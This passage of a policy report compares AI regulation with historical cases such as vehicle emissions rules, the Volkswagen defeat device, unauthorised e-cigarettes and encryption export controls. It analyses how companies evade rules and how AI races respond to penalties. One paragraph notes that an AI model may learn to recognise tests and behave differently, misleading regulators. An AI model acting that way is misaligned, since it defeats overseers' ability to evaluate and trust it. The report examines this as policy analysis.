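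The first converters appeared on 1975 models. Because lead ruins the catalyst, the EPA also had to make oil companies supply petrol with almost no lead. The rest of the reduction took much longer. According to the EPA's chronology, *Milestones*, the government postponed the original hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits to 1978, then again to 1980 and 1981. Congress also postponed the nitrogen oxide limit to 1981 and relaxed it from 0.4 grams per mile to 1.0. New cars first met the amended limits in 1981.

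The carmakers were right that they could not meet every limit on time, but their more alarming forecasts were wrong. The industry met the 1975 interim limits, which were 83% below the emissions of a car without controls, and did not shut down. Although the deadline slipped by five or six years, the technology still arrived much sooner than it probably would have if Congress had waited for carmakers to adopt it voluntarily.

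The new standard also applied only to the vehicles the law covered. The 1975 limits were for "light duty vehicles", and the court concluded from the records of Congress that legislators had meant passenger cars, not light trucks. The EPA did not announce until 1999 that light trucks would have to meet the same national limits as cars. American sales of light trucks, which include sport utility vehicles, grew from 2.2 million in 1980 to 8.2 million in 1999. Buyers had many reasons to prefer larger vehicles, so looser emission rules explain at most part of that growth.

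### Honda's engine

While Detroit's carmakers were asking for more time, Honda built an engine that met the 1975 limits without a converter. *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine* (Abernathy and Ronan, 1980), a study for the US Department of Transportation, describes how it worked. A spark plug lit a small pocket of fuel-rich mixture, about 5% of the total, which ignited a much thinner mixture in the main cylinder. The thin mixture burned slowly and more completely, leaving less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel.

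In December 1972 the EPA tested three cars with Honda's CVCC engine at its Michigan laboratory, including one with 50,000 miles on it. Honda's own account, *Introducing the CVCC*, says the engine was the first to pass. Time's *Honda Comes Clean* reported that Honda then told the EPA it no longer wanted a postponement.

American engineers objected that Honda's engine would use too much fuel, lack power and not suit large cars. Abernathy and Ronan found that tests by the EPA and others had disproved these claims. From 1974 to 1977, Honda's cars had the best estimated fuel economy of any cars the EPA tested.

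Honda had a commercial reason to try, because it had less than 5% of the Japanese passenger car market in the mid-1960s and needed something that Toyota and Nissan did not have. It also had less to lose than a company with billions of dollars invested in conventional engines. Honda had begun its emissions research before the 1970 Act because it expected stricter rules in its export markets, so the Act only partly explains its work.

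Honda's success proved that a car could meet the limits, but not that the whole American industry could do so by 1975. Ruckelshaus noted in April 1973 that nobody in the proceedings seriously claimed that carmakers could meet demand in 1975 without conventional engines. Catalytic converters eventually became standard equipment, and Honda adopted them too. Honda's engine mattered to regulation mainly as evidence, because a regulator can learn a lot from one small firm that meets a rule when every large firm calls it impossible.

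### Converters and airbags

Carmakers faced another technology-forcing rule in the same years. In 1969 the Department of Transportation moved to require automatic crash protection, in practice airbags, with a first deadline in 1973, but airbags did not become compulsory for nearly 20 years. Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, compared the two cases and attributed the different outcomes to politics and to how the agencies implemented the rules, rather than to cost or complexity.

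Lee and colleagues summarise an earlier version of this argument. Once the EPA had suspended the emission limits for one year, it could not postpone them again without an act of Congress, so carmakers had little to gain from lobbying the agency. The road safety agency could postpone its own rule, so carmakers had good reason to keep asking for delays. Lee and colleagues object that Gerard and Lave treat the technology as a "black box". Carmakers had to develop both devices with outside suppliers, and making a product work reliably in millions of cars is much harder than introducing a first version. With only two cases, it is hard to say how much each explanation contributes.

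A rigid deadline can also lack credibility. Hudson's *Regulator credibility* reproduces a passage noting that General Motors and Ford invested heavily in emission controls, while Chrysler may have held back because it doubted that the government would enforce the Act. The court's remark about a shutdown suggests that Chrysler's doubt was reasonable. If the only sanction is closing an industry on which millions of people depend, a company may reasonably bet that the government won't impose it.

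Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation*, reviews the wider research and lists twelve conditions that make innovation more likely, none of which guarantees it. They include credible enforcement, competition among the regulated firms, and at least one promising technical route. California's 1990 requirement for zero-emission cars led to a decade of lobbying and lawsuits but few new vehicles, and the state had to scale it back. Weak enforcement can also encourage the wrong inventions, such as the software Volkswagen used to cheat emissions tests.

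Current AI safety laws require much less than the Clean Air Act did, partly because regulators have no equivalent of a limit on exhaust in grams per mile. No accepted test measures the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe, so the EU's Code requires the developer itself to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. SB 53 is also looser than either of the car rules because a developer in California can relax its own promises by publishing a new framework with its reasons, whereas carmakers had to ask a government for relief.

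### The Brussels effect

A law can also set standards outside the country that passed it. In 2012 the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the European version of this the "Brussels effect". Companies adapt to EU rules to sell in Europe, then apply them worldwide because running two systems costs more. Bradford lists five conditions for the effect: a large market, a regulator able to enforce its rules, stricter rules than elsewhere, a regulated activity that cannot easily move to another jurisdiction, and a product that is expensive to split into regional versions.

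Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied the idea to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published by GovAI in August 2022. They thought companies would probably apply at least parts of the EU's rules worldwide, especially large American technology companies whose products the AI Act would class as "high-risk". But the paper came out three months before ChatGPT and analysed a Commission draft that had no separate duties for general-purpose models, so its argument needs to be tested again for frontier models.

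The EU market is large enough for its rules to influence industry standards. It has about 450 million people, and in GovAI's later count of releases, the big American developers launched roughly nine in ten models there at the same time as at home. CSIS found that the EU's rules also cover more models, risks and types of harm than any American state law. But they are not the strictest on every point. Illinois will require an annual independent audit from 2028, which the AI Act does not, so a company that wanted one set of practices worldwide would have to combine rules from several places.

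The EU's ability to enforce its rules is more doubtful because the AI Office has a small staff. The Commission has proposed adding 38 employees, but funding for them depends on the EU's 2027 budget, according to Soares (2026), *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

Relocating does little to help a developer avoid the AI Act, because the Act applies to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer has its offices. A developer that moved to California would still have to comply or give up its European customers.

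Most of the uncertainty concerns the last condition. A company that stays in the EU will keep a single version of its product if:

W < D

- W is what it would cost the company to follow the EU's rule in the rest of the world, including lost sales.
- D is the cost of building and running a separate version for the EU.

Suppose an EU rule makes the invented firm's model slightly less useful. The firm has $50 billion in revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, and applying the rule everywhere would reduce its sales outside the EU by 1%. At a profit margin of 50%, it would lose $200 million in profit (W). If the rule concerns a filter on the model's answers, the firm will switch the filter on only for European users, for perhaps $1 million. If the rule concerns the training itself, a separate European model might cost $300 million, so the firm will follow the rule everywhere. The earlier in the production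 process a company has to split its product, the more likely it is to keep one version.

| Requirement | Can a developer limit it to the EU? |
|---|---|
| Respecting copyright holders' objections to training | Only by training a second model |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | No, if the same weights serve every market |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Hardly. The results hold wherever the company offers the same model |
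| Filters, age questions and consent forms | Yes, according to the user's location |
| Reports to the AI Office | Yes |
| Release date | Yes |

The effect should therefore be strongest for security, testing and the choice of training data, and weak for anything a company can add after training. Experience so far fits the prediction of a weak effect. OpenAI introduced its age questions for Italian users in 2023, and Apple has kept Siri AI off European iPhones while selling it elsewhere. The prediction of a strong effect is harder to check, because companies reveal little about how they secure and test their models, or why.

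Hart notes that multinational firms often design products to meet the strictest market's rules, partly because they expect other countries to adopt similar ones. AI developers have less reason to expect this while the US government opposes most state AI laws.

### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice is the clearest example of a voluntary document that companies can use to show compliance. Soares reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included no Chinese developers.

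Parts of the Code describe what leading companies were already doing, such as writing a safety framework, but other parts go further. According to METR, a signatory should bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, and the Code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days before release. In April 2025, three months before the Code appeared, the Financial Times reported that some people testing OpenAI's models had only days to do it. A signatory must also send the AI Office a detailed report before it puts a model on the EU market. If companies follow these provisions, the Code has changed how they work, but outsiders can't easily check because they see at most a summary of the reports.

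Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. (Soares names the signatory as X, the social network that xAI owns.) xAI objected to the rest of the Code, particularly to what it regarded as overreach on copyright. The law still applies in full. xAI can use the Code to show that it manages systemic risks, but it has to persuade the AI Office in some other way that its documentation and copyright policy comply. Signing the safety chapter did not guarantee careful behaviour, since the scandal over Grok's sexualised images followed within six months.

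Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta has the same legal duties as OpenAI or Google, and it must show that it meets them through what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". The Commission has warned companies that do not sign to expect more requests for information. Signatories also have a small advantage because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under a code when it sets a fine.

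So far neither choice has made an obvious difference. By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no formal proceedings against Meta under the AI Act. The companies it reportedly planned to proceed against, OpenAI and Anthropic, had both signed the whole Code, but they had also had the most publicised incidents, which probably influenced the Commission more than their signatures did. Signing the Code has become the usual way for large Western developers to comply, but Meta's example suggests that a company with enough lawyers can operate without signing it.

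### Safety frameworks before and after SB 53

Safety frameworks became common before any law required them. Google DeepMind published one in May 2024, after Anthropic and OpenAI had done so. Leading AI companies began signing voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul that month, which included publishing a framework. CSIS counts 20 signatories. In February 2025, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks and xAI published a draft. By the end of 2025, at least twelve companies had one.

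California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly wrote existing industry practice into law. CSIS finds the same pattern across the American states, where laws close to industry practice have passed and more demanding ones have failed. The laws of California, New York and Illinois, the EU's Code and the Seoul commitments all call for a framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce the risks, and some public disclosure. This similarity is weak evidence of a Brussels effect, because American and European officials could both have copied the companies. In 2025, Anthropic published a model transparency framework that it intended legislators to use.

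The law changed the legal status of companies' frameworks. Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked embarrassment and perhaps a claim that it had misled the public. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the meaning of one phrase was a question of law, and OpenAI had to defend its reading.

There is less evidence that the law improved the content. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53. It covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and the company described much of it as a development of practices it had followed for years. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. This is a sensible way to promise more than the law requires, but the stronger promises may not be enforceable. Other companies could do the same, or they could write more cautiously,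 since lawyers who know that each sentence can lead to a fine will probably prefer "we may consider" to "we will".

Some earlier changes to the content of companies' frameworks fit the EU's Code better than California's law, SB 53. The Code requires signatories to assess "harmful manipulation", the use of AI to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale. SB 53 does not mention this risk. Google DeepMind added it to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code appeared. The company said the addition built on its own research, so the timing suggests but does not show that the Code influenced the change. OpenAI, by contrast, had stopped treating persuasion as one of the main dangers in its public framework in April 2025, before the Code was final. It later signed the Code, so it now has to assess manipulation for the AI Office regardless of what its public framework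 covers.

xAI may be the clearest example of a company responding to outside pressure. It missed its own May 2025 deadline for a final framework, then signed the Code's safety chapter at the end of July. It published the framework about three weeks later, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature. The Code, the bill and criticism of the delay could each have sped up publication.

The law's effect on weaker companies may matter more than its effect on Anthropic or Google. A developer that starts building frontier models in 2027 and is covered by California law will need a safety framework from the start, even if it never signed the Seoul commitments. The legal requirement also makes it harder for a company under commercial pressure to drop its framework entirely, although the company can still weaken it.

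### The postponed high-risk rules

The AI Act's most demanding requirements outside general-purpose models apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or controls a safety function in a machine. Most of these rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products in August 2027. The AI Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security.

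The European Commission's main justification for proposing to delay parts of the EU AI Act in November 2025 was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act requires, for example, an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the committees were still working on them when it proposed the delay.

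American carmakers knew exactly what the law required but did not know how to build a car that met the requirement. Many providers of high-risk AI could probably comply if someone told them what "appropriate" meant for their product. In that respect, they have a stronger case for more time than the carmakers had, because they cannot supply the missing definition through engineering.

The EU's delay is also weaker because the Omnibus set no interim requirement for high-risk systems comparable to those Ruckelshaus set for carmakers. When he gave them an extra year, he still halved the hydrocarbon limit and made them fit converters in California. The EU could have asked providers to keep basic records or report serious failures in the meantime, since neither depends on a finished standard.

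Leventhal's worry about the best-prepared company applies here too. A firm that spent money to be ready by August 2026 gained no advantage over a rival that assumed the deadline would be delayed. Its work may still be useful once the rules apply, unless the final standards require something different. But other companies will have noticed that waiting was cheaper, so some will wait again.

The Commission originally proposed to start the high-risk rules once the standards were available, and by the new dates at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. That was probably the better choice, because company experts help to write the standards, and a flexible date would have rewarded them for working slowly. If the standards are still incomplete in late 2027, postponing the rules again will require another change in the law. Congress made such changes for the carmakers, and a one-year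 suspension became a delay of five or six years.

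## Evasion and relocation

A company that does not want to meet a rule may be able to avoid it altogether and keep its product in use, even if legislators do not postpone the rule. The argument that regulation slows dangerous development depends on developers being unable to do this, but companies in other industries have done it for years at a time.

A company evades a rule when it keeps a product in use without meeting the rule, and it can do this in four ways. It can relocate the regulated activity to a place where the rule does not apply. It can break the rule and conceal the breach from the authorities. It can offer a product for sale without a permission that the law requires, often quite openly. It can also stay outside the rule's scope, for instance by using a model only internally where the law covers only models on sale.

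Better enforcement can reduce concealment and illegal sale, which break the law. Relocating a project or keeping it outside a rule's scope is usually lawful, so more inspectors will not help much. Legislators may have to change the rule or persuade other governments to adopt it.

### Uber's move to Arizona

In mid-December 2016 Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco, with an employee in the driver's seat, but refused to apply for the permit California required. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber moves self-driving fleet to Arizona after program shut down in California*, Uber argued that the permit was only for cars that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring them, which its prototypes could not yet do. The state disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars on 21 December. Two days later Uber moved the fleet to Arizona (Etehad, 2016, *Uber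 moves its self-driving cars to Arizona after California revokes registration*). Twenty other companies, including Tesla and Google, were following California's rules at the time.

Arizona registered self-driving cars like any other vehicle. Its main additional requirement was that someone inside or outside the car be able to direct its movement if necessary. Governor Doug Ducey said the state welcomed Uber's cars "with open arms and wide open roads."

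On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when a crash was unavoidable, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, partly to run more cars.

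The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's inattention. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's "insufficient oversight" among the contributing factors. Uber stopped testing on public roads in every city the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor ordered a suspension. Uber resumed testing in December 2018 with two people in each car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

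Obeying California's rules might not have prevented the fatal Uber crash in Arizona. California's permit required insurance, trained test drivers and public reports on crashes and on how often drivers had to take over, but not a second crew member or an expert review of the software. Uber could evidently meet these conditions, since it obtained a permit in March 2017 and ran a few cars in California while doing most of its testing elsewhere. The evidence more clearly shows weak oversight in Arizona, which had attracted the tests by requiring very little. The NTSB recommended that the state require each developer to submit a safety plan and have experts review it before granting a permit. It found that Arizona had not begun to develop such a process since the crash.

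Uber could easily escape California's rule because the rule applied only where the cars drove, and the company could truck them elsewhere. Whether the AI Act applies, by contrast, depends on where a model's customers are. A state that limited training only within its own borders would have the same problem California had, because a company could train its models in another state and still serve users in the first.

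### Volkswagen's diesel fraud

Volkswagen stayed in its markets and hid its breach of emissions limits. From 2008 it sold diesel cars in the United States as a clean alternative to petrol. Their software detected the official laboratory test and ran the emission controls fully only then. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. By the time US regulators exposed the fraud in September 2015, it involved about 11 million vehicles worldwide, nearly 600,000 of them in the United States.

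Official tests had missed Volkswagen's emissions fraud for seven years. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found the first evidence almost by accident. It wanted to show European governments that diesel cars could be clean, so it hired engineers at West Virginia University to test three models sold in the United States on the road with portable equipment. Two Volkswagens emitted up to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly met it. The results came out in May 2014.

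Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update, but California's air regulator tested them again and found that emissions were still too high. Officials questioned the company for a year, but it admitted what it had done only after Californian and federal officials threatened its future sales by refusing to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

By 2020, the scandal had cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion in fines, settlements, repairs and repurchased cars, or about €2,700 per vehicle. If honest compliance would have cost €300 per car, which is only an assumption, the fraud would have made financial sense under the deterrence formula as long as Volkswagen thought the chance of exposure was below about one in nine. After several years without detection, its managers may well have thought so. Courts in the United States and Germany later sent some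 of the people responsible to prison, a penalty that the formula for companies does not include.

An AI developer could also hide a breach, much as Cruise left out of a federal report that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Outsiders can test a released model in ordinary use, as West Virginia University engineers did with Volkswagen's diesel cars and Reuters did with Grok. They can't test a company's claims about its security or its unreleased models, so exposing a breach there depends on employees, official inspections or an incident too large to hide.

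An AI model may learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it, whereas someone at Volkswagen had to write the software that recognised the emissions test. An honest AI developer could therefore give a regulator misleading results. The AI Office has the right to inspect a model's weights and run its own tests, unseen by the provider. This should help with deliberate fraud but may not be enough to detect a model that has learned to recognise tests unintentionally.

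### Unauthorised e-cigarettes

Illegal e-cigarettes are sold largely in the open in the United States. Companies need FDA authorisation to sell new tobacco products, including e-cigarettes. By December 2025 the FDA had authorised 39 e-cigarette products, all tobacco or menthol flavoured, but thousands of others were on sale in ordinary shops.

In the latest measurement, *Sales of Unauthorized E-Cigarettes in the United States, December 2025* (Schoute, Kittle and colleagues, 2026) matched the FDA's list against four weeks of checkout data from convenience stores, supermarkets, petrol stations and similar outlets. Unauthorised products accounted for 69.4% of spending. Legal products made up 93.1% of tobacco-flavoured sales, 26.1% of menthol sales and none of the sales of fruit, sweet and other flavours. Nearly all disposable devices were illegal.

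The true share could be higher or lower. The data leave out vape shops and online sellers, where unauthorised products may be more common. But companies can change an authorised product's label without telling the public, which makes some legal products hard to identify. Schoute and colleagues counted probable matches as legal. Counting only exact matches would raise the unauthorised share to 77.5%.

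Truth Initiative's *U.S. retail sales data show 86% of e-cigarette sales are for illegal products* gave an earlier figure of 86.3%. The difference does not prove that enforcement is working, because the earlier count used a list of only 34 authorised products and the FDA has since authorised those of Juul, a major brand. That made Juul's sales legal without any change in what shops sold.

The enforcement record is thin for a market of this size. *Combating Illicit Substances* (2026), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor, counted 88 actions by the Justice Department in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. Fifty of them only added a business to a list of non-compliant online sellers. Officials told the GAO that they had too few cases to meaningfully assess their staffing needs.

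Border seizures are larger but still remove little of the supply. In 2025 the FDA and customs officers stopped more than 6 million e-cigarettes worth over $120 million. British American Tobacco, which has an interest because it sells authorised products, values the illegal market at about £7 billion a year. If that is roughly right, the seizures amounted to between 1% and 2% of it. According to HealthDay's *Crackdown on vapes falling short, report finds*, one seizure of 3 million devices in 2024 equalled about 4% of a month's Chinese e-cigarette exports to the United States.

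Action against a single brand can reduce its sales, but a brand can return under other product names. After the FDA moved against the disposable e-cigarette brand Esco Bars in 2023, its weekly sales fell to about two-thirds below the level researchers would otherwise have expected. Sales of Fume, another disposable brand, dipped after an import ban and then recovered as the company launched new products, according to Fortune (2023). In the third quarter of 2023, about 98% of Fume's American sales came from products not on the FDA's import list.

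Suppliers have since begun moving production. On 30 October 2026, police and federal agents raided a warehouse in Chino, California, and found about 850,000 vapes and components, including items from leading Chinese brands. The Straits Times' *US authorities raid factory making illegal Chinese vapes* describes the raid as the first evidence that major Chinese labels had moved some production into the United States, where border checks can't stop it. It also reports that British American Tobacco and its rival Altria say tougher enforcement has affected the market.

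The government has also become less consistent about what it wants to stop. In May 2026 the FDA (2026) said it would generally not prioritise enforcement against unauthorised products whose applications it had accepted and was still reviewing, with exceptions such as designs that appeal to children. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, has sued to overturn the policy, arguing that it allows potentially thousands of products to stay on sale indefinitely without the authorisation the law requires (*Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids v. FDA Complaint*, 2026).

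In August an appeals court overturned the FDA's refusals for more than 1.2 million flavoured products (Anderson, 2026, *US court overturns FDA vape denials over unlawful rule*). The court ruled that the agency had unlawfully imposed a standard that amounted to a "de facto ban". In December, however, the FDA proposed a procedure for detaining suspect products for up to 30 days while it decides whether to seize them (Tobacco Reporter, 2026, *FDA Proposes Rule to Detain Potentially Violative Tobacco Products*). A seller could reasonably conclude from these events that a product that is illegal today may be tolerated or approved next year.

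Approval before sale is the strictest kind of rule this report has considered, but it has failed to keep most of this market legal. Customers want flavours that the legal market does not offer, and small importers have little to lose by supplying them. The closest parallel in AI is probably the trade in "nudification" apps. Frontier models are different because only a few large companies sell them. Users can still undermine a ban on such a model, as some Italians apparently did in 2023 when they looked for ways to keep using ChatGPT. But the company has too many other customers to risk selling the model secretly in a country that has banned it.

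### Models used only inside a company

A developer may be able to avoid a law that covers products by not selling its model. This matters because the strongest models are often internal. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites a METR estimate that the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes between a model and an AI system, which combines a model with the software and tools that let it do something. The rule on "own use in the Union" covers systems, but for general-purpose models the Act's article on scope mentions only placing them on the market. A company could therefore argue that the Act does not cover a model it uses only internally.

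Pistillo thinks the better argument points the other way, at least for most internal models at frontier companies. It has four steps:

1. To make a model useful for work such as programming, the company has to connect it to tools, data and computing power. The model then becomes part of an AI system.
2. When employees in the EU start to use that system, the company has put it into service for its own use.
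3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, covers a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service. It states that the model should then count as placed on the market.
4. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply.

Recital 97 also exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the condition that the model must not pose a systemic risk, which would normally rule out the exemption for a frontier model. Freshfields notes that the Commission's later guidelines list internal use that is essential for providing a product or service to others as an example of placing a model on the market.

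There are reasonable objections. A recital can help a court interpret the law, but it can't override the articles, and legislators may have deliberately left internal models out of the article on scope. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It is also unsettled what "in the Union" means for a company whose European employees never use the model. Pistillo points out that the Act covers some foreign systems if people use their output in the EU, and that output might include research results that an American laboratory shares with its European staff.

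The exemption for scientific research is probably the hardest question, because an AI laboratory could describe almost everything it does as research. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, because science must be the "sole purpose", which excludes a model with several uses, and because the Act separately exempts "product-oriented" research only until the model or system goes into service.

Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law to distinguish the two kinds of research. That law treats work as scientific if it takes place under controlled conditions and in quantities of less than a tonne a year. It puts research aimed at developing a product or improving production in a different category. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive in order to study deception would be exempt, but a model that helps to build the company's next commercial product would not.

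The comparison with chemicals is sensible but not binding. EU privacy law points towards a broader reading of "scientific research", which includes technological development and privately funded work. A company would presumably rely on that reading instead.

Andrš concludes that companies can't assume a model falls outside the Act just because they keep it in-house. That seems right. For models with systemic risk, the argument for coverage is stronger than the argument against it, mainly because the Commission, which enforces the Act, has published much the same view. Excluding these models would also be odd, since the Act would then cover weaker systems used inside a company but not the most capable ones. But no court has ruled on the question, and a company facing a fine of 3% of its turnover would have good reason to seek a ruling.

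Even if the Act applies, an internal model has no customers to complain about it and no outside testers to examine it, so the AI Office would depend heavily on what the company reports. Because the duty is unclear and violations are unlikely to be detected, internal use is one of the easier ways to avoid the rules in practice.

### Models that anyone can download

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, even though the model is easy to find and the developer is often well known. If the developer deletes its own copy, withdraws the licence or pays a fine, the copies other people have made will still work. Users can also modify the model, including its safeguards, without the developer's help.

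Italy's action against DeepSeek affected access to the app but not to the model's weights. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI that Europe isn’t* (2026) points out that the weights remained available on sites such as Hugging Face while the app was missing from Italian stores. Anyone who ran the model on their own computers sent no data to DeepSeek, so the availability of the weights did not defeat the purpose of a privacy order, though it would have defeated an order to remove a model because it was good at hacking.

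The AI Act applies to open models with systemic risk and to foreign developers that offer them in Europe. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, argues that these rules are hard to enforce once a model has been widely copied, and proposes legal duties for the platforms that distribute models. This could help for a time, because most people download models from a few well-known sites and many prefer to pay a hosting company to run them. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each, more than eight typical AI chips of that period could hold. But compressed versions need far less memory, and a determined user could find a copy elsewhere.

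For much of the 1990s, the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption software by classing it as a munition, which companies needed a licence to export. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting e-mail, and copies soon appeared in other countries. Federal investigators spent about three years on the case and closed it in 1996 without charging him. In 1995 MIT Press had published the program's full code as a book, which the export rules did not cover.

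Commercial companies mostly obeyed the export controls. Netscape, maker of the leading web browser, offered Americans encryption with 128-bit keys and most foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in about eight days, using idle time on roughly 120 computers. The controls therefore left many ordinary users abroad with worse security, while anyone who wanted strong encryption could get it from PGP or a foreign supplier. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The government dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000, under pressure from the software industry and a lawsuit arguing that code was protected speech.

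The comparison with PGP works well for a finished model, because people can copy a file of weights as easily as they copied PGP. It fails for training, because nobody can train a frontier model on a personal computer, which was all Zimmermann needed to write PGP.

California's threshold is 10^26 operations. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and does useful work 40% of the time, would need about 8,000 years to reach it. Reaching it in 100 days would take around 29,000 such chips and tens of megawatts of electricity. Newer chips are faster, but a project of that size still needs a large data centre, a power supply and hardware that very few manufacturers make. A government can find these and, if it has the legal power, restrict them.

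That advantage is likely to shrink for any given level of capability. As chips and training methods improve, a smaller group can build what only the leaders could a few years earlier. Some chips also get past the controls, as the allegations of illegal supply to China suggest. Controls can probably delay the spread of a dangerous capability but can't stop it permanently.

### What makes a rule hard to escape

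The features that seem to matter most are a visible product, a large customer base that the company does not want to lose, few sellers, intermediaries that can refuse service, and an expensive input.

| Case | Visible? | Many customers at stake? | Few sellers? | Intermediaries that could refuse? | Costly input? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | Yes | No | Yes | Few | Yes, but easy to move |
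| Volkswagen's diesels | The cars, but not the breach | Yes | Yes | Few | Yes |
| Unauthorised e-cigarettes | Yes | Few for each importer | No | Shops, but many sell them | No |
| Encryption software | Yes | Only for commercial firms | No | Few | No |
| Frontier model sold online | Mostly | Yes | Yes | App stores, cloud and payment companies | Yes |
| Frontier model used internally | No | No | Yes | Cloud and chip suppliers | Yes |
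| Downloadable model after release | Yes | Few | No | Hosting sites, in part | No longer |

No single feature of an industry is enough to prevent evasion. Volkswagen had millions of customers and very few competitors, yet it evaded emissions rules for seven years because the breach was invisible. Its customer base mattered once outsiders had found the evidence, because the company could not give up the American market. By contrast, any inspector can find an illegal e-cigarette in a shop, but closing one importer leaves hundreds of others.

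Intermediaries help enforce rules only if they would lose more by selling a non-compliant product than by refusing to. Large retailers kept unrated video games off their shelves because they cared about their reputation with parents. Many convenience stores sell unauthorised vapes because the sales are profitable and penalties are unlikely. Apple and Google are probably more like the large retailers, at least while regulators are watching them.

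Safety rules are probably hardest to avoid for a large company that sells a frontier model over the internet. They are probably much easier to avoid with an internal model, because the expensive hardware may be all that outsiders can see. To have much effect on a downloadable model, an authority has to act before the model is published, which is difficult because neither the EU nor the United States requires prior approval.

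## Effects on competitors and on the race to build advanced AI

Even a rule that no developer can escape may fail to make anyone safer, because customers who lose one product can switch to another. The argument that regulation slows unsafe AI development assumes that rivals will not offer an equally unsafe substitute. Whether they do depends on who they are and whether the same rule applies to them.

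### Who replaces a blocked product

Sometimes a non-compliant project's customers move to a compliant rival. When crypto exchanges dropped the stablecoin USDT in Europe, licensed issuers faced less competition, and Waymo kept its driverless cars on Californian roads after Cruise lost its permits. Legislators hope for this outcome, but it improves safety only if compliance is a good sign of safety, and the mostly procedural checks in current AI laws do not guarantee that. Customers may also choose the best-known firm, as websites did when they kept using Google and Facebook after the GDPR took effect.

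If regulation restricts an AI supplier, its customers may switch to an equally careless rival that the law doesn't cover, such as a foreign developer or anyone who offers a copy of a downloadable model. The danger then stays about the same, while the regulator loses the influence it had over the original supplier.

When a rule keeps a product off the market, competitors don't gain its customers if none of them has an equivalent product or if the same rule blocks them all. The danger from the product then disappears, along with its benefits. For a frontier model, this situation lasts only until another developer builds a model with the same capability.

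A competitor can gain customers without making faster progress in research, so a rule's effect on dangerous development depends on whether it changes how quickly and carefully each developer works. Researchers can't run experiments on this with real companies, so most of the evidence comes from mathematical models of races.

### A race between two invented firms

In this example with invented numbers, firms A and B compete to build a product that will earn $10 billion for whichever finishes first. Each can work carefully, which costs an extra $0.5 billion, or skip the safety work and go faster. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A fast firm beats a careful one nine times in ten, but a fast winner has a 20% chance of causing a disaster and earning nothing.

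If both firms are careful, each expects to earn $4.5 billion. If both go fast, each expects $4 billion. If only one goes fast, it expects $7.2 billion and the careful firm expects $0.5 billion. Each firm therefore expects to earn more by going fast, whatever the other does. So both go fast, although each would expect to earn more if both were careful, and they face a 20% chance of disaster.

Now suppose a regulator penalises fast work, and each firm expects the penalty to cost it $4 billion on average. Careful work is then more profitable than fast work, so both firms work carefully and each earns more than it did without the rule. The smallest expected penalty that guarantees this is $3.5 billion. With an expected penalty between $2.7 billion and $3.5 billion, a firm will work carefully only if it expects its rival to do so too.

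| Situation | A | B | A's expected profit | B's expected profit | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fast | Fast | $4.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 20% |
| Penalty on both | Careful | Careful | $4.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 0% |
| Penalty on A only | Careful | Fast | $0.5 billion | $7.2 billion | 18% |
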